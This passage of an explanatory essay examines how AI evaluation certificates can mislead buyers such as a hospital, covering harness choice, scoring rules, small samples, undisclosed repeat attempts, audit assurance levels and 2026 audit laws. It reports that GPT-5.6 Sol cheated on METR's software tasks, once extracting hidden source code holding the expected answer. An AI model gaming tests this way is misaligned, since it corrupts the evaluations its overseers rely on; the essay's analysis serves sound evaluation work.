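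| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but barely affected it in the other. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. A reader would therefore learn very little from a certificate that named the model and the reasoning setting but not the harness.

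Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison implies a 92-point lead for Astra, but its lead in the Standard harness was 55 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

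The hospital should look for a result from a harness that resembles its own software, for instance one that lets a user keep rephrasing a request.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

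| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks, so that estimate's interval is very wide. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

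Refusal tests have a similar problem with answers that begin by refusing and then help anyway. If the evaluator counted 30 such answers among Model K's 980 refusals in 1,000 requests, a rule that excluded them would reduce the refusal rate from 98% to 95%. The certificate should include the scoring rule, the number of answers it affected, and the result under any other reasonable rule. The evaluator should also choose the rule before seeing the answers, so that it can't pick whichever gives the more convenient result.

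### What OpenAI told METR and what it could block

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

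Readers can work this out because METR listed what OpenAI gave it. METR could query the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's interface and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

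A developer's right to block or change a report matters even if the developer never uses it on a published report, because readers can't tell how many reports went unpublished. The certificate should list everyone who could block or change the text, the reasons they were allowed to do so, and any changes they requested.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose Model K answers 300 test requests and never gives a harmful answer. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

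(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The evaluator can therefore give 1% as a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean test would have been unlikely. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

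A hospital whose users send 10,000 harmful requests a year could still get up to 100 harmful answers from a model that passed all 300 trials.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the evaluator wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the rare request that works.

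A certificate should give the sample size behind each percentage for the same reason. If Model K refused 980 of 1,000 requests, a 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 97% to 99%. If it refused 49 of 50, the observed rate would still be 98%, but the interval would extend down to about 89%.

### Passing on the tenth attempt

A certificate with the correct sample size can still be misleading if the developer made other attempts and didn't disclose them. A model with a 10% chance of passing a test has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The attempts might use fresh questions, slightly different versions of the model, or ten evaluators each bound by a confidentiality agreement.

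Suppose a safe version of Model K would pass a single test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, and the hospital initially thinks the two equally likely. A pass on the only attempt should make the hospital about 90% confident that the model is safe. If the developer could try ten times and publish only a pass, the hospital should be only about 61% confident, because an unsafe model would usually pass at least once in ten attempts. If the hospital learned that the other nine attempts had all failed, it should be almost certain that the model was unsafe.

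Meta entered 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which let a few companies test many variants at once and did not require them to publish every score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified the variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by collecting random matches from the site between January and March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release. They found another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images.

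Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so they ran their own experiment. They entered two identical copies of a small model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so this gap could easily be luck. But a company that may keep the higher score benefits from that luck. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

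Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best of them raises the score more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, so its size is unclear. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

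Trying 27 variants and releasing the best is acceptable, but the published score is misleading when readers take it for the result of one attempt.

### Registering tests in advance

Singh and colleagues want the ranking to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit, for example three, on how many variants a company may test at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their tests, as scientists do, by recording their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know any results.

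For Model K, the evaluator would post an entry on a public register before sending the first request. The entry would contain a digest of the private questions, a digest or commitment for the weights, the number of requests, the scoring rule, the pass mark, and a publication date. By that date the evaluator would have to post either the result or the reason there is none. If Model K had ten entries and one published pass, anyone could see that the other nine entries had no published pass.

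The register works only if it includes tests that the developer would rather not disclose. The evaluator should make the entry, because a developer could leave out a test it expected to do badly on. All evaluators should also use the same register, or a developer could have ten of them test its model without readers knowing. Registration can't stop a developer from practicing privately, but a developer that has never seen the questions can practice only on its own imitations of them.

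Some tests should remain confidential for a time, for example when the model is unannounced. The evaluator could then publish only a digest of the entry and reveal the text when the model is released. A developer that abandoned the model would have to reveal only that a test took place.

### A completed certificate for Model K

With these details, Model K's certificate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
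|---|---|
| Result | Refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests in English (95% interval: about 97% to 99%) |
| Configuration | Weights 7c41…, with digests of the system prompt, filters and settings; no tools |
| Harness | One request per conversation, one answer per request |
| Scoring rule | Partial help counts as failure; empty replies repeated, 12 cases |
| Other attempts | One earlier registered test of this version: refused 71%, before a filter update |
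| Seen by the evaluator | Questions, answers, grading, the enclave's signed report |
| Told by the developer | 7c41… is the March release; customers receive the same filters |
| Developer's rights | Five days to remove trade secrets; could not block the result; requested no changes |
| Payment | Fixed fee from the developer |
| Valid until | 30 June, or an earlier change listed below |

The row for other attempts is perhaps the most useful to the hospital. It shows that much of Model K's refusal rate comes from a filter, so the hospital should check that its supplier keeps the filter on.

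Brundage and colleagues want the full report to include the audit's scope, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, any reservations, and recommendations for fixing problems. It should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. A developer that refused to provide a digest of its weights could then expect the certificate to record the refusal. The company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

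### Limited and reasonable assurance

A certificate should also show how thorough the evaluation was. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, requires an auditor to gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as that a company's accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong.

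A statement of limited assurance about Model K's identity might read "We found nothing to suggest that the endpoint was serving another model". An evaluator who never checked could truthfully write the same. A statement of reasonable assurance would read "In our opinion, the endpoint was serving the March release", and the evaluator would need evidence for it that is independent of the developer's account.

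Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal signals, test logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment; secret training |
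| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation; surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

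The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, not safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, including which model they are testing. From AAL-2 upwards, they check that the audited model is the deployed one, for example with behavioural fingerprints. Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, as part of a scheme to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors.

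For the hospital, a single level could hide an important difference. An enclave might give strong evidence that weights 7c41… answered the questions, while the evaluator had only the developer's word that customers receive the same filters. Rating the whole evaluation AAL-1 would understate the evidence about the weights, but any higher level would overstate the evidence about delivery. The evaluator could avoid this by giving separate levels for loading, testing, reporting and delivery. The certificate would be longer, but a buyer could see which of the four needs more evidence.

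### Which changes should end a certificate

Brundage and colleagues argue that a certificate should be valid only while its assumptions hold. It should list those assumptions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model, and the changes that would require another evaluation. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require one.

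The answer depends on the claim, as it does when deciding whether two systems count as the same model. For Model K's refusal rate, a reasonable list would be:

| Event | Effect on the 98% refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Ends the certificate |
| Compressed copy or new fallback model | Ends it, unless the evaluator tested that version |
| New system prompt or looser filter | Ends it |
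| New tools or longer memory | Suspends it until a retest |
| New servers or serving software | No effect if a short retest finds no difference |
| Someone publishes a new way round the filters | Suspends it, although the model has not changed |
| Flaw discovered in the enclave | Suspends the claim about which weights ran |
| Error discovered in the grading | Withdraws the result |

Unlike the others, the last event means the certificate was wrong from the start. When a certificate lapses, its result is still a true record of the March test but no longer describes the current service. The register should distinguish lapsed certificates from wrong ones, because a patient harmed in April may need to know whether the April certificate was out of date or had never been right.

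A certificate that a model cannot do something dangerous needs stricter conditions. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness and no reported change to the model. Anyone who had used the lower score to certify the limits of the model's abilities would then have had to withdraw that conclusion. Such a certificate should lapse when someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, even if the weights, prompt and filters stay the same.

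The hospital also has to know when a change has happened. Without an enclave's digests, it depends on the developer's announcements and on repeated fingerprint and refusal checks. If both fail, an end date limits how long the hospital relies on an outdated certificate.

The date should reflect how often the model changes. GPT-4o was retrained five times in roughly its first year. If updates arrive at random at that rate, the chance that a certificate still describes the current weights is about 66% after one month, 29% after three months and less than 1% after a year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the American accountants' body AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC have announced a joint service that includes quarterly retests of AI agents. For a model that changed as often as GPT-4o, a quarterly test would usually be out of date before the next one.

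Constant retesting has drawbacks too, because it uses up private questions and evaluators' time, and customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings if certificates lapsed every few days. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the schedule to what is being checked, with automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour, a review after each release or serious incident, and a deep examination of the company's management once or twice a year.

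### What new rules ask auditors to certify

Several American states and the White House took up outside audits of AI in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape some of these laws and is enthusiastic about them.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before releasing a new or modified model. Because audits are annual and not tied to releases, a hospital that buys a version released in June may have a January audit of the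 company and, for the version itself, only the developer's own report.

California has started by regulating auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for them. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. What a California auditor will have to certify therefore depends largely on the working groups. Virginia has so far only asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

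The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers versions in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send regulators a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, describing the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ. They must update the report if, for example, further training or new tools undermine its conclusions. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or they cannot find evaluators despite searching in good time. The full report goes to regulators, so a hospital may never see it.

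The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump in September 2026. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The outside assessor determines whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

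That wording lets the company decide what it intends. If Model K's developer designed its filter to stop 60% of harmful requests, and the filter stops 60%, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. None of the four promises requires the auditor to identify a model version or publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set a common testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

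| Rule | What the outsider examines | Link to a model version | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, once a year | Separate developer's report for each new or modified model | An independent third party |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | Registered auditors only |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale risks of a particular model | Developer's report describes the versions | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
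| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | None | An "independent" auditor or evaluator |

Avani Desai objects that the accord never defines "independent". She points out that a firm could help to design a company's safety controls and then assess them, and that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such requirements. But the gap she describes is plain from the accord's text, and paid auditors have misreported even under much more detailed rules.

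There are good reasons to audit companies as well as models. A developer may use a dangerous model internally without selling it, or secure the weights so poorly that someone steals them, and testing Model K's endpoint would reveal neither. Legislators may also hesitate to prescribe particular tests because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes, it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. But a law can require an auditor to identify the version, harness and scoring rule without dictating the test.

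A large customer could demand the same in its contract, and notice of any change that would end the certificate. A single hospital probably lacks the bargaining power to do this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of their purchases, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence.
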